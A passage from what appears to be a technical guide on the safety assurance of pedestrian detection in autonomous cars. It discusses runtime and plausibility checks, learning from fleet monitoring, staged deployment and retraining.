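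Such a check is poorly suited to detecting reliance on the stripes. A person on bare asphalt is not an unusual image, and the training data may contain thousands of similar roads, so the input can look entirely ordinary even when the detector misses the person. Published results are also discouraging, since the monitor that Salvi and colleagues tested caught none of the hazardous misses within its reduced ODD. Burton warns that some errors, including missed objects, may have no effective check during operation, in which case the design has to address them.

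A plausibility check is more promising. If the detector reports a person on the crossing and loses them as soon as they step off the stripes, the system can detect that something is wrong, because people don't vanish. But this works only for people the detector has already found.

Before a check counts as evidence, the team has to measure what share of the relevant misses the check catches, whether it catches them early enough to brake, and how often it intervenes unnecessarily. Unnecessary interventions are difficult to measure on the road because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. The team has to reconstruct from recordings what would have happened without the intervention, and the result depends on how it models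 other people's behavior.

### Learning from the fleet

Monitoring after release is the only one of these measures that can add cues to the list. Engineers can trace a missed pedestrian back to a new cue and include it in C2. But a detector produces no record of a person it has missed, so the team needs another source, such as a radar track, a driver who takes over or a near-collision, and must show how many misses that source reveals.

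Suppose that 1,000 cars each encounter 100 pedestrians a day, and that an unlisted cue causes a dangerous miss once in a million encounters. One such miss occurs every ten days. If monitoring reveals a quarter of them, the team learns of the problem after four misses on average, or 40 days. If the repair takes another 30 days and the cars must stay on the road, three more misses occur in the meantime. With 10,000 cars, the team still learns of the problem after four misses on average, which now takes four days, but 30 more occur during the repair. A smaller fleet therefore reduces the number of misses during the repair, but not the number before discovery.

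This favours a gradual release. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, which uses CBI to predict how long a fleet is likely to operate without failure and sizes each deployment stage accordingly. Safe operation at one stage then supports the next. The prediction assumes stable conditions, so the team should treat a new city as a new environment and monitor how often people cross the road away from crossings.

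The quality of the records limits what the team can learn from them. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records failures but not whether each was a miss or a false alarm, even a conservative analysis of it can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. To help identify spurious cues, the log should also contain the software version, the road conditions and the images. A table that records only whether stripes were present can confirm a known problem, but to find a new cue, engineers need to see what else the people the model missed had in common.

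The repair involves retraining, so D3 applies, and the team must repeat its tests and the search in Sn3. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that carry over some confidence from an earlier version if there is good reason to believe the new one is better. Showing that the detector now finds the people it used to miss is not enough to establish that it is better, because it may miss others.
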